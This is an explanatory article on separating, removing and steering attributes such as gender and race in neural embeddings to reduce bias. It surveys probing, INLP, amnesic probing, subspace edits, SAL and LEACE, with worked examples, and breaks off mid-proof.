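# Separating, suppressing and amplifying information in neural embeddings to reduce bias

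## Embeddings and the unwanted information in them

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network uses to represent an input, such as a word, a document, a photograph or a person's record. The list has a fixed length (768 numbers in the language model BERT), so it can be treated as the coordinates of a point, and inputs with similar content tend to have nearby points. A single embedding mixes many kinds of information. For example, the embedding of a biography reflects the subject's profession, but also the text's language and grammar, and signs of the subject's gender. Over the past decade or so, researchers have built methods that separate one kind of information from the rest and then remove, weaken or strengthen it, usually in the hope that decisions based on the edited embedding will be less biased. The *attribute* is the information they want to change, such as gender, and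 the *task label* is what the system should predict, such as profession.

Most people who use embeddings did not train the network that makes them. They run their texts through a frozen model, a trained network whose weights they leave unchanged, and store the output. For classification, they then train a small classifier to predict the task label from the stored vectors. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) does this for biographies with the language models BERT, GPT-2, DeepSeek-LLM-7B and LLaMA-3.2-1B. A search engine uses the same kind of vectors without a classifier. It embeds every document once, embeds each query as it arrives, and returns the documents whose vectors are nearest to the query's. Both systems inherit whatever information the frozen model encoded in its vectors.

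Word embeddings are the clearest example of how unwanted information enters an embedding. The network learns from which words occur near each other, so words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. *Compositional Fusion of Signals in Data Embedding* (Guo, Xu et al., 2023) gives the example of "doctor" and "nurse", which have similar vectors because both occur near "hospital" and "patient". This procedure does not distinguish facts about meaning from facts about society. If the training texts mostly call nurses "she", the vector for "nurse" picks up that association in the same way it picks up the one with "hospital".

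Leaving an attribute out of the training labels doesn't keep it out of the embedding. Guo and colleagues embedded film viewers using only their ratings and found signals of the viewers' age and gender in the embeddings. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*, trained a network to tell about eight thousand people apart by their faces and found that single units responded to gender and race, though the labels included neither.

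One usually cannot find the coordinate that holds the unwanted information and delete it. In *The Geometry of Distributed Representations for Better Alignment*, Dev (2020) describes this as a trade-off of compression. Giving every word in a vocabulary its own coordinate would take about 100,000 coordinates. An embedding uses far fewer, but as a result nobody can say what a given coordinate stands for.

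### A classifier that reads biographies

A standard test case in this field is a classifier that predicts a person's profession from an online biography. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, chose this task because recruiters, increasingly helped by software, perform a similar one. They searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines that open with a name followed by "is a" and a job title. They found 397,340 English biographies in 28 professions, ranging from 1,406 rappers to 118,400 professors. They used the job title in the first sentence as the label and gave the classifier only the rest of the text. They determined gender from the pronouns and acknowledge that this two-way split leaves some people out.

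They turned the biographies into numbers in three ways: a list of which words occur, the average of the words' embeddings, and a recurrent neural network. In every version the chance that the classifier recognised someone's profession depended on gender. The *true positive rate* is the share of people in a profession whom the classifier correctly assigns to it. For surgeons, using the word lists, it was 71% for men and 54.5% for women. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test set but only 11.6% of the surgeons whom the classifier found:

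$$\frac{0.146 \times 0.545}{0.146 \times 0.545 + 0.854 \times 0.71} \approx 0.116$$

The classifier tended to miss people of whichever gender was the minority in a profession, so a recruiter who relied on it would shrink that minority further. In a simulation where the people correctly recognised in each round became the candidates for the next, the imbalance kept growing.

To reduce the gaps, De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names, pronouns and titles such as "mr" and "ms" from the biographies, then retrained the classifiers. Overall accuracy stayed roughly the same and the gaps shrank, but in some professions they remained very large. With averaged word embeddings, the correlation between a profession's share of women and its gap fell only from 0.86 to 0.71. The scrubbed biographies also still contained information about gender. On a gender-balanced sample, where guessing would score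 50%, a new classifier identified the subject's gender 65.5% of the time using word lists and 68.2% using the recurrent network.

Words like "women", "husband" and "mother" provided some of the gender information that the missing pronouns would have given. So many other words correlate with gender to some degree that deleting them all would leave no biography. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call such substitutes redundant encodings and cite them as the reason that telling an algorithm to ignore an attribute does not work.

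Some of the leftover signal may not be stereotype, however. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that men and women in the same profession may specialise in different things. If so, some of the information about gender is also information about the work, and removing the gender information will also remove some information about the work.

### Directions, classifiers and probes

Editing the embedding instead of the text requires some geometry. The *dot product* of two vectors multiplies them coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results, so for (1, 2) and (3, 1) it is 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5. It grows with the length of the vectors, which is often unhelpful when comparing documents. Dividing it by both lengths gives the *cosine similarity*, here 5/(√5 × √10) ≈ 0.71. A value of 1 means that the vectors point the same way, and 0 that they are at right angles. Not every language model places similar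 sentences close together by this measure. Plain BERT's embeddings capture sentence similarity poorly, so Guo and colleagues used SBERT, a version of BERT with extra training for this purpose.

*Covariance* measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. It is the average product of their deviations from their means. For example, suppose an embedding model encodes four biographies, the first two of men (coded 0) and the last two of women (coded 1). A coordinate with the values 1, 3, 5, 7 across these biographies has a covariance of 1 with gender, while one with the values 2, 6, 2, 6 has a covariance of 0.

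A *projection* flattens the embedding along a chosen direction. Given a direction $u$ of length 1, it replaces the embedding $x$ by

$$x - (x \cdot u)\,u$$

For $x = (3, 1)$ and $u = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, removing the component of $x$ along $u$ gives $(1, -1)$, whose dot product with $u$ is zero. Doing this to every input removes all differences between them along $u$ and leaves everything at right angles to $u$ unchanged. In word embeddings, the direction from "he" to "she" is a well-known candidate for $u$.

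Flattening a direction can prevent a linear classifier from recovering an attribute while a nonlinear classifier can still recover it. A *linear classifier* picks a class by checking whether a weighted sum of the coordinates passes a threshold, so its boundary is flat (a straight line in two dimensions). A *nonlinear classifier*, such as a neural network with a hidden layer, can have a boundary that bends. Suppose the men's embeddings lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the women's at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each coordinate has zero covariance with gender, and no straight line separates the men from the women. But the product of the two coordinates is 1 for every man and −1 for every woman, so a nonlinear classifier can classify all four embeddings correctly.

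A *probe* is a classifier trained on finished embeddings only to test whether an attribute can be predicted from them. *Leakage* is how well a probe still predicts the attribute after an edit, compared with guessing. Probes are also useful for testing unedited embeddings. Simai and colleagues predicted gender from BERT, DeepSeek and LLaMA embeddings of biographies with at least 99.4% accuracy, compared with 53.7% for always answering "man".

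In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a network to tell happy tweets from sad ones, using emojis as the labels and deleting them from the text. Half the tweets in each class were labeled "Black" and half "white", so race didn't help predict sentiment. A probe on the network's embeddings still predicted race correctly 64.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

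That probe used tweets from the collection known as DIAL, and a "race" probe on DIAL is really a dialect probe, because nobody in the dataset stated their race. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, gathered 59.2 million tweets by 2.8 million users and inferred the labels from the words people used and the census figures for the places where they tweeted. They call the census figures "a rough proxy", and note that not all African Americans speak African-American English and not all of its speakers are African American.

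A probe's failure to find information in an embedding is weaker evidence than a success, because a stronger probe might have found it. Simai and colleagues therefore use a probe with five hidden layers, whereas much of the earlier work used one.

### Three meanings of "bias"

The literature uses "bias" for at least three faults, and a cure for one may do nothing for the others.

**Unequal treatment of social groups** is the fault in the surgeon example. Hiring audits test for it by sending employers the same résumé under different names. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) introduced WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences about 40 occupations, to test for it in software that works out whom a pronoun refers to. The pronoun's gender has no bearing on the right answer in these sentences, but the three systems tested scored an average of 21.1 F1 points higher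 when that answer fitted the stereotype ("she" for the nurse) than when it went against it. F1 runs to 100 and counts both missed and false links. Zhao and colleagues note that failing the test shows that a system is biased, but passing it does not rule out bias.

**Reliance on a spurious correlation** means using a link between attribute and task label that holds in the training data but should not guide the decision. The usual example is recognising blond hair in CelebA, Liu and colleagues' collection of some 200,000 celebrity photographs, each labelled for forty attributes. About 94% of the blond faces are labelled "female" (*Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, 2023), so a network can do well by detecting women. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues trained a standard network on 162,770 of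 these images, only 1,387 of which showed blond men. It was right 94.8% of the time overall, but only 41.1% of the time on the group where it did worst.

This fault can also occur in data that isn't about people. Sagawa and colleagues also found it in photographs of birds, where a network that had learned to rely on the background was 97.3% accurate on average but 60.0% accurate on the worst combination of bird and background.

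**Distances distorted by language or source** matter when a search engine uses the embedding. Suppose vectors have one coordinate for vaccines, one for football and one for language (1 for French, −1 for English). A French query about vaccines is at (1, 0, 1). An English page about vaccines, at (1, 0, −1), has cosine similarity 0 with the query, while a French page about football, at (0, 1, 1), scores 0.5 and ranks higher. Setting the language coordinate to zero changes the scores to 1 and 0. The problem is hard because real embeddings do not keep language in its own coordinate. Any label of origin can distort distances in the same way. In embeddings of shops derived from payment data, Dev isolated and removed a location component that separated merchants in San Francisco from merchants in Manhattan.

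### Measures

For the first two faults, researchers rely on a handful of standard measures. Suppose a classifier sorts 200 biographies into surgeons and others, with these invented results:

| | Men | Women | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 100 | 100 | |
| Actual surgeons | 50 | 20 | |
| Surgeons labelled "surgeon" | 40 | 10 | |
| Others labelled "surgeon" | 10 | 4 | |
| Share labelled "surgeon" | 50% | 14% | Demographic parity gap: 36 points |
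| True positive rate | 80% | 50% | True-positive-rate gap: 30 points |
| Accuracy on surgeons | 80% | 50% | Worst-group accuracy: 50% |
| Accuracy on others | 80% | 95% | |

*Demographic parity* requires the decision to be independent of the attribute, so the classifier must label the same share of each group "surgeon". Hardt and colleagues have two objections, which the table can illustrate. First, a classifier could satisfy parity by keeping its 50 men and adding 36 women picked at random, which would do little for the women who are surgeons. Second, a classifier that made no mistakes would fail parity, since it would label 50% of the men and 20% of the women "surgeon".

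Their own proposal compares only people with the same true label. *Equal opportunity* requires equal true positive rates, the quantity measured in the biography study. *Equalized odds* also requires equal false positive rates (20% and 5% in the table). An error-free classifier satisfies both criteria. However, both treat the true labels as given. If past discrimination kept women out of surgery, a classifier can satisfy both criteria and still reproduce women's underrepresentation.

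Each of the 28 professions has its own gap, and papers often combine these into one number by squaring them, averaging the squares and taking the square root. This gives large gaps more weight, so gaps of 30 and 10 points give about 22 rather than their plain average of 20. The score can still be good when one profession has a large gap, because it is averaged over all 28.

*Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest accuracy over all combinations of attribute and task label. In the table it is 50%, for female surgeons, although the classifier labels 83% of all biographies correctly. Worst-group accuracy is the natural measure for spurious correlations because the groups that don't fit the correlation are usually small and have little effect on the average.

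However, the score is still an average within each group, which can hide large weaknesses. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), one earlier method's excellent score fell by about 34.7% when the experimenters changed the make-up of the smallest group.

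## An attribute that is present and an attribute that is used

A probe tests an embedding, while a true-positive-rate gap describes a system's decisions. Concluding that a classifier is biased by gender because a probe can predict gender from the embedding skips several steps, each of which can fail.

The weakest claim is that the attribute is *present*, meaning that the embedding and the attribute are statistically dependent. *Mutual information* measures how dependent they are. For an embedding $X$ and an attribute $A$ it is

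$$I(X;A)=\sum_{x,a} p(x,a)\,\log_2\frac{p(x,a)}{p(x)\,p(a)}$$

The mutual information between an embedding and an attribute is zero exactly when the two are independent. It is 1 bit for the four embeddings at the corners of a square, where no straight line separates men from women, because each corner belongs to only one gender. This is the maximum for an attribute with two equally common values. For real embeddings, nobody knows the probabilities needed to calculate it. *Encoding of Demographic and Anatomical Information* (2025) uses a neural network to estimate the mutual information, while *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) defines encoding as dependence and measures how well a classifier can predict the attribute.

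An attribute can easily be present in an embedding, since even a network that only copied its input would preserve every attribute in it. *Before the Choice* (2026) points out that a deterministic model's embeddings cannot contain information that its input lacked.

An attribute is *readable* by a family of probes if some probe in that family predicts it better than the best constant guess on new data. In the square example, the attribute is present but not linearly readable. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) found something similar in real embeddings. Classifiers that copy the labels of the nearest embeddings predicted patients' race at close to chance level for almost all models, and linear probes failed for some, but a small neural network could still predict it.

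A system *uses* an attribute if changing only that attribute's information in the embedding would change the output. A classifier that gives a coordinate zero weight doesn't use it, even if that coordinate cleanly separates men from women. Language models can also fail to use information that is easy to read from their embeddings. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), on trials where a model had answered wrongly, a linear probe on its final-layer embeddings found the correct answer 73.9% of the time, 37 times the chance rate.

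Using an attribute is harmful only if it makes decisions worse by some standard, and choosing that standard is partly an ethical question. A language model that uses whether the subject is singular or plural to choose between "lock" and "locks" is just following English grammar. Similarly, the clinical thresholds for severe left ventricular hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart muscle, depend on age and sex, so a classifier that uses both may be following the guidelines.

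Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, measured readability and harm on the same chest X-ray embeddings. Linear probes on embeddings from the radiology network RAD-DINO predicted sex almost perfectly (1.00 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing) and age less well (0.90). Yet the diagnostic classifiers wrongly called sick men and sick women healthy at nearly the same rate, while they made this mistake 13.6 percentage points more often for patients under 40 than for the largest age group. The gaps looked different in a second X-ray collection, so the pattern may not be general. But *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026) also found that how strongly medical image models encode age does not predict how much they rely on it.

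### What a probe's score can show

A probe can succeed on an attribute that the system ignores. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the probe may be detecting something correlated with the attribute (word frequency, for example, partly predicts part of speech), that a powerful enough probe can exploit noise, and that later layers may never use what the probe found.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared the information a probe can decode with the information a model uses. They told the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly and used a linear probe to decode truth from its embeddings. They then obtained 16,384 features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents an embedding as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. They ranked the features by their alignment with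 the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The top 200 features in each ranking had only 22 in common.

Over five runs, deleting 23 features from both lists changed 10.5% of the answers. Deleting the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe changed 5.9%, and deleting random features changed 1.0%. The probe's features therefore had some effect, but its weights were a poor guide to which features mattered most.

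A failed probe is just as hard to interpret, because a different probe may still find the attribute. In *Shielded Representations*, Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023) used a linear method to remove gender from word embeddings. A new linear classifier then recovered gender only 55.0% of the time, but a nonlinear classifier recovered it 94.4% of the time.

Similarity measures can also miss an attribute that a linear probe finds easily. In *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) had chat models play 30 characters and tried to identify the character from the models' embeddings. For Llama-3.1-8B, cosine similarity scored 0.77 and a linear probe scored 0.97, where guessing would again score 0.5.

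### Amnesic probing

Testing whether a model uses an attribute requires an intervention. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed grammatical properties from BERT's final word embeddings and passed the edited embeddings to the layer that predicts words. If BERT uses a property, removing it should make the predictions worse.

They removed each property with *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP). INLP trains a linear probe, removes the directions the probe uses from the embeddings, and then trains another probe on the result. It stops when a new probe does little better than always giving the most common answer. Because any damage to an embedding can hurt predictions, they also removed an equal number of random directions for comparison.

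| Property | Probe accuracy (most common answer) | Directions removed, of 768 | Word accuracy before | After removing property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
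| Named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of an attribute that is present but unused. Probes predicted them accurately, yet removing them slightly improved word prediction. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with how much removing a property hurt word prediction.

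This result applies to BERT's last layer when the word to be predicted is visible in the input. When the experimenters hid the word, removing phrase boundaries hurt prediction a little more than removing random directions, and the middle layers mattered most. An attribute can therefore be called "unused" only for a particular layer and task.

The top row of the table is much weaker evidence. Removing 738 of 768 directions destroys most of the embedding regardless of what those directions encode, and removing random directions did nearly as much damage. When Elazar and colleagues gave the correct grammatical relations back to the model and retrained the final stage, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, so INLP had removed other information too. INLP can also remove too little. After they removed coarse part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers could still detect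 it, losing only 6 to 13 points.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran three of the tests. With INLP, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property's own directions in two of the three, including fine part of speech, where the original study had found a large effect. They also tried *mean projection*, which removes the differences between the average embeddings of the classes and needs only 45 directions for fine part of speech. Word accuracy fell from 94.1% to 65.4%, but was 93.9% when random directions were removed instead. With LEACE, a formula that achieves linear guardedness (no linear classifier can beat a constant guess), accuracy was 71.0%. So BERT seems to use part of speech, but much less than the original drop to 12.3% suggested. These figures come from single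 runs, though Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report that repeats gave similar results.

### When the probe learns the wrong direction

In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argue that INLP has a more basic problem than removing too many directions. It assumes that a probe trained to predict gender finds the gender direction. They prove that the probe can find a different direction even when the gender information alone is enough for perfect accuracy.

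The proof starts from conditions that should favour the probe. The embedding is frozen, with task and attribute in separate coordinates, and the attribute's coordinates separate its two values perfectly. Training maximises the *margin*, the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. The crucial condition is a correlation among the examples nearest the boundary of a probe that uses only the attribute's coordinates. For these examples, the task coordinates must also separate the attribute's values.

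The problem appears in an invented example with four biographies, where the first coordinate of each embedding holds profession (positive for surgeons) and the second holds gender (positive for men).

| Biography | Original embedding | After one projection |
|---|---|---|
| Male surgeon | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Female nurse | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Male nurse | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) |
| Female surgeon | (1, −3) | (2, −2) |

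A probe that uses only the second coordinate classifies everyone's gender correctly with a margin of 1. But a probe along $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, which mixes gender and profession, is also always correct and has a margin of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, so training selects it. Removing that direction gives the male surgeon and the female nurse identical embeddings, which destroys the information about their professions. Gender can still be read from the other two embeddings. A second round of INLP removes the remaining direction and sets all four embeddings to zero.

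Kumar and colleagues then tested INLP on real classifiers without imposing these conditions. They first trained "clean" classifiers on data in which the attribute took only one value, so the classifiers could not learn to use it. A good removal method should not change such a classifier's decisions. One task was to decide whether a sentence contradicts another, with negation words as the unwanted attribute. Whenever the attribute and the task label were correlated in the data given to INLP, INLP eventually reduced the classifier to guessing. Stopping early did not solve the problem, since on an artificial dataset the classifier relied on the unwanted attribute more after some rounds of INLP than it did before the first round.

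This is a serious objection to amnesic probing, because a researcher using the method would interpret the fall in accuracy as evidence that the clean classifier had been using the attribute. Kumar and colleagues prove a related result for adversarial training, in which a network is trained both to perform its task and to make a probe fail. An embedding that keeps some of the attribute can have a larger task margin without making the probe more accurate, so training may favour that embedding.

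Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, reply that the critics had tested removal but not replacement. An intervention can switch a subject between singular and plural instead of erasing its number. They scored edits of BERT's embeddings, with 1 as the best score, on *completeness* (how fully the edit changed the target property) and *selectivity* (how little it changed another property). INLP scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity. AlterRep, which uses the same classifiers to switch the property, scored 1.00 and 0.72. A possible reason is that every subject in an English sentence has a number, so erasing it creates embeddings unlike any that BERT or the probes have processed. This is a good defence of interventions as a way to study use, but it doesn't answer the criticism of removal.

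In another reply, Iskander and colleagues address the information INLP loses over many rounds. They move each embedding to the boundary of a nonlinear probe instead of repeatedly removing dimensions. But their method still depends on what a probe learns, and Kumar and colleagues conjecture that any method that relies on a probe can fail in the same way.

Mean projection needs no trained probe. In the example above it would work perfectly, because the average man is at (0, 2) and the average woman at (0, −2), so they differ only in gender. But if there were three male surgeons for every male nurse, and three female nurses for every female surgeon, the averages would move to (0.5, 1.5) and (−0.5, −1.5). Removing the difference between them would then also remove some of the information about profession, so mean projection avoids the margin problem but not the problem caused by the correlation.

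### Where an attribute sits

The simplest edit sets one coordinate to a constant, but this removes the attribute only if that coordinate holds all of it. If the attribute lies along a direction that mixes many coordinates, a projection can remove it. The attribute may also occupy a *subspace* (the set of all combinations of several directions) or a curved region, as in the square example.

Embeddings can encode even a familiar attribute, such as age, along more than one direction. *Shortcut or Overlap?* removed the direction that separates people over 60 from younger people in embeddings of eye images, but a linear probe could still partly predict age in years. With the RETFound model, the probe explained 19% of the variation in age, down from 65% before the removal. Sun and colleagues found that 10 directions out of 4,096 held most of the information about which character a chat model was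 playing. These differed from the 10 directions along which the embeddings varied most, so an attribute's subspace may be hard to find without labels.

There is also some evidence of curvature. Canby and colleagues got the most reliable edits from nonlinear methods in BERT's first nine layers and from a linear method in the last three.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, compared a coordinate edit with a subspace edit on CLIP, a network that embeds images and captions in a shared space. The coordinate method, SFID, uses a classifier to choose the 100 of CLIP's 512 coordinates that best predict an attribute. It replaces their values with averages from images on which that classifier was unsure. Their own method, SPD, finds directions with INLP, projects them out, and adds back the same neutral value for every image. They then trained linear probes on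 the edited embeddings of face photographs:

| Attribute | Guessing | Unedited | SFID | SPD, 1 direction | SPD, 5 directions | SPD, 10 directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 14.3% | 71.4% | 70.9% | 71.5% | 27.5% | 19.1% |
| Gender | 50.0% | 94.7% | 94.0% | 92.9% | 67.7% | 59.3% |
| Age | 11.1% | 60.2% | 59.6% | 60.2% | 30.0% | 29.6% |

Replacing almost a fifth of the coordinates or removing a single direction barely affected the probes' accuracy. Removing five directions eliminated much of the information the probes could detect about the targeted attribute and mostly preserved information about the others. Removing ten affected the other attributes more; for example, removing ten directions for age reduced the accuracy for race from 71.4% to 30.8%.

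Zhao and colleagues also report that the coordinates chosen for different attributes overlap, which they take as evidence of entanglement. Gender and race shared 37 of their 100 coordinates. Age and race shared 20, about as many as random selection would give (100 × 100/512 ≈ 19.5), so this part of their argument is weaker than they suggest.

The difference between the methods nearly disappeared when CLIP was used to sort photographs into 52 occupations. The demographic parity gap of one CLIP model fell from 11.6 to 10.2 with SFID and to 9.9 with five-direction SPD, and the difference between the two results was well within the reported uncertainty. SFID reduced the gap about as much as SPD, even though it had left race, gender and age almost fully readable in the face photographs.

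## Removing an attribute from the view of linear classifiers

Most erasure methods are designed to hide an attribute only from linear classifiers. This covers a common case, because the last layer of a classification network is usually linear and can't use information that no linear classifier can detect. The linear problem also has an exact solution, published in 2023 after seven years in which each new method fixed a fault in an earlier one.

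### One direction for gender

*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) studied word embeddings of 300 numbers each, which a network had learned from Google News articles. In these embeddings, subtracting "woman" from "man" gives nearly the same vector as subtracting "queen" from "king". Unfortunately, subtracting "homemaker" from "computer programmer" also gives nearly that vector.

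Their remedy assumes that the differences between the vectors of gendered word pairs share a direction. They took ten pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father", and subtracted one word's vector from the other's in each pair. A single direction $g$ accounted for most of the variation in the ten differences, although they were not parallel.

They then edited the embeddings in two steps. *Neutralise* applies to words that are not gendered by definition, such as "nurse". It removes the component along $g$ and rescales the result to length 1:

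$$w \leftarrow \frac{w-(w\cdot g)\,g}{\lVert w-(w\cdot g)\,g\rVert}$$

*Equalise* applies to pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather", which should differ in gender and nothing else. It averages the two vectors, removes the average's component along $g$ to get a vector $\nu$, and moves the two words to

$$\nu \pm \sqrt{1-\lVert\nu\rVert^2}\;g$$

Suppose gender is the first of three coordinates. "Grandmother" is at (0.6, 0.8, 0), "grandfather" is at (−0.6, 0, 0.8), and "babysit", already neutralised, is at (0, 1, 0). The dot product of "babysit" with "grandmother" is 0.8, and with "grandfather" it is 0, so neutralising has not removed the stereotype. Equalising moves the grandparents to (0.82, 0.4, 0.4) and (−0.82, 0.4, 0.4), and both dot products become 0.4.

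Someone has to decide which words to neutralise. Bolukbasi and colleagues listed 218 gendered words from dictionary definitions, then used a linear classifier to extend the list to 6,449 of the 3 million words and phrases in the full embedding. Equalising also removes some legitimate differences. For example, one can "grandfather" a regulation but not "grandmother" it.

To test the result, they generated 150 analogies for "she" and "he" and asked ten crowd workers about each. The share of analogies that at least half of the workers considered stereotyped fell from 19% to 6%. The edit changed the embedding's completion of "he is to doctor as she is to" from "nurse" to "physician". Scores on three standard tests of word similarity and analogy changed by at most 0.4 points.

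*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) argued that the edit had mostly hidden the bias. Removing one direction out of 300 leaves most similarities between words unchanged. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", which also used to be closer to "she".

A clustering algorithm, given no labels, split the edited vectors of the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words into two groups. Bias was measured before the edit, and words gendered by definition were excluded. The groups matched the words' original bias 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the unedited vectors. A nonlinear classifier trained on the edited vectors of 1,000 words predicted the original bias of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy, down from 98.3% before the edit.

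These findings are consistent with the earlier ones. Bolukbasi and colleagues measured bias mainly along the direction they removed, so a large improvement was almost guaranteed. They were also aware of indirect bias. For example, "receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", and they attributed 67% of its similarity to "softball" to gender. But they gave only a few examples of how the edit affected such links. The indirect links are probably the ones that matter for hiring software because, as Gonen and Goldberg point out, a résumé classifier can learn to prefer some male-biased words and generalise to others without using "he" or "she".

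### Learning the directions from data

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, addressed this by using classifiers to find the directions. They used the direction from "he" to "she" only to label words as male-biased or female-biased, then removed any direction that predicted the labels. Their method, INLP, repeatedly trains a classifier and projects out the direction it finds, and amnesic probing later relied on it.

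For an attribute with two values, the first classifier's decision depends on the embedding $x$ only through the dot product $w_1 \cdot x$, where $w_1$ is its weight vector. Projecting $w_1$ out of every embedding makes this product zero, so the classifier becomes useless. The vectors for which the product is zero make up the classifier's *nullspace*, which gives the method its name. The projected embeddings no longer vary along $w_1$, so the second classifier has to use a direction $w_2$ at right angles to $w_1$, and so on. After the last round, INLP combines the projections into one that removes all the directions.

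Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on GloVe, another set of word embeddings. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%. Accuracy was 54.4% after removing ten learned directions, but still 80.7% after removing ten directions derived from hand-picked word pairs.

The clusters that Gonen and Goldberg had found also disappeared. A score for the overlap between the clusters and the gender labels fell from 100% to 0.31%. But the neighbourhoods changed much less. The correlation between a profession's original bias and the share of its neighbours with that bias fell from 0.852 to 0.734 after INLP. A small neural network could still recover gender 85.0% of the time.

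For the biographies, Ravfogel and colleagues applied INLP to embeddings from a frozen model and trained a linear profession classifier on the result. They modified INLP by training each round's gender classifier on biographies from one randomly chosen profession, because a linear classifier can sometimes detect an attribute within a group, such as nurses, even when it can't across the whole dataset. With BERT embeddings, they trained 300 gender classifiers, each of which could remove one of the 768 directions.

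### Fewer directions

INLP removes whatever the current classifier uses, with no guarantee that this is the best direction to remove. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) introduced R-LACE, which fixes the number of directions in advance and searches for the best ones. It sets up a game between a linear predictor with weights $\theta$ and a projection $P$. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) writes the game as

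$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{P}\;\sum_{n}\ell\left(y_n,\;\theta^{\top}P x_n\right)$$

Here $y_n$ is the attribute of the $n$th input, $x_n$ is its embedding, and the loss $\ell$ penalizes bad predictions. Training alternates between updating the predictor to reduce the total loss and updating the projection to increase it. The average of two projections is usually not a projection, which makes the set of projections awkward to search. R-LACE therefore searches over all such averages and converts the result to a projection at the end.

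*Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022) introduced spectral attribute removal (SAL), a method that uses no classifiers. SAL calculates the covariance between each coordinate of the embedding and each column of attribute labels. It then uses singular value decomposition to rank directions in the embedding by how strongly they covary with the attribute, and projects out the top few.

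SAL took 0.35 seconds to compute the projection for BERT embeddings of biographies, while INLP took 35 minutes. SAL also worked better when few labels were available. Shao and colleagues trained a sentiment classifier on 100,000 tweets and supplied race labels for only 5,000 of them. When race and sentiment were uncorrelated, the classifier's accuracy stayed at 76% after SAL but fell to 57% after INLP, compared with 50% for guessing.

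*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reached a similar conclusion about mean projection, which equalises the groups' averages. A single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed fewer of the words' nearest neighbours. But neither paper proved that its shortcut was sufficient.

### Why zero covariance is enough

*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) supplied the missing theory. It defines an embedding as *linearly guarding* an attribute if, for any convex loss, no linear predictor of the attribute has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction. A linear predictor computes a score $b + w \cdot x$ from an embedding $x$. A loss is *convex* if the loss at the average of several scores is never more than the average of their losses. The usual losses for training linear classifiers, such as that of logistic regression,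 are convex.

They prove that an embedding linearly guards an attribute exactly when every coordinate of the embedding has zero covariance with the attribute. For a categorical attribute, this means that every category has the same average embedding. For the short proof, let $Z$ be 1 for women and 0 for men, let $p$ be the share of women, and let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ be the average embeddings of women and men.

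First, zero covariance and equal averages are the same condition, because

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z)=E[XZ]-E[X]E[Z]=p\mu_1-p\big(p\mu_1+(1-p)\mu_0\big)=p(1-p)(\mu_1-\mu_0)$$

and $p(1-p)$ is not zero if both groups exist.

Next, equal averages imply guardedness. Because the loss is convex, any linear predictor's average loss on women is at least the loss it would have if every woman received the women's average score, and likewise for men. These average scores are $b + w\cdot\mu_1$ and $b + w\cdot\mu_0$, which are equal when $\mu_1=\mu_0$. So the predictor does no better than a constant predictor that gives everyone this score.

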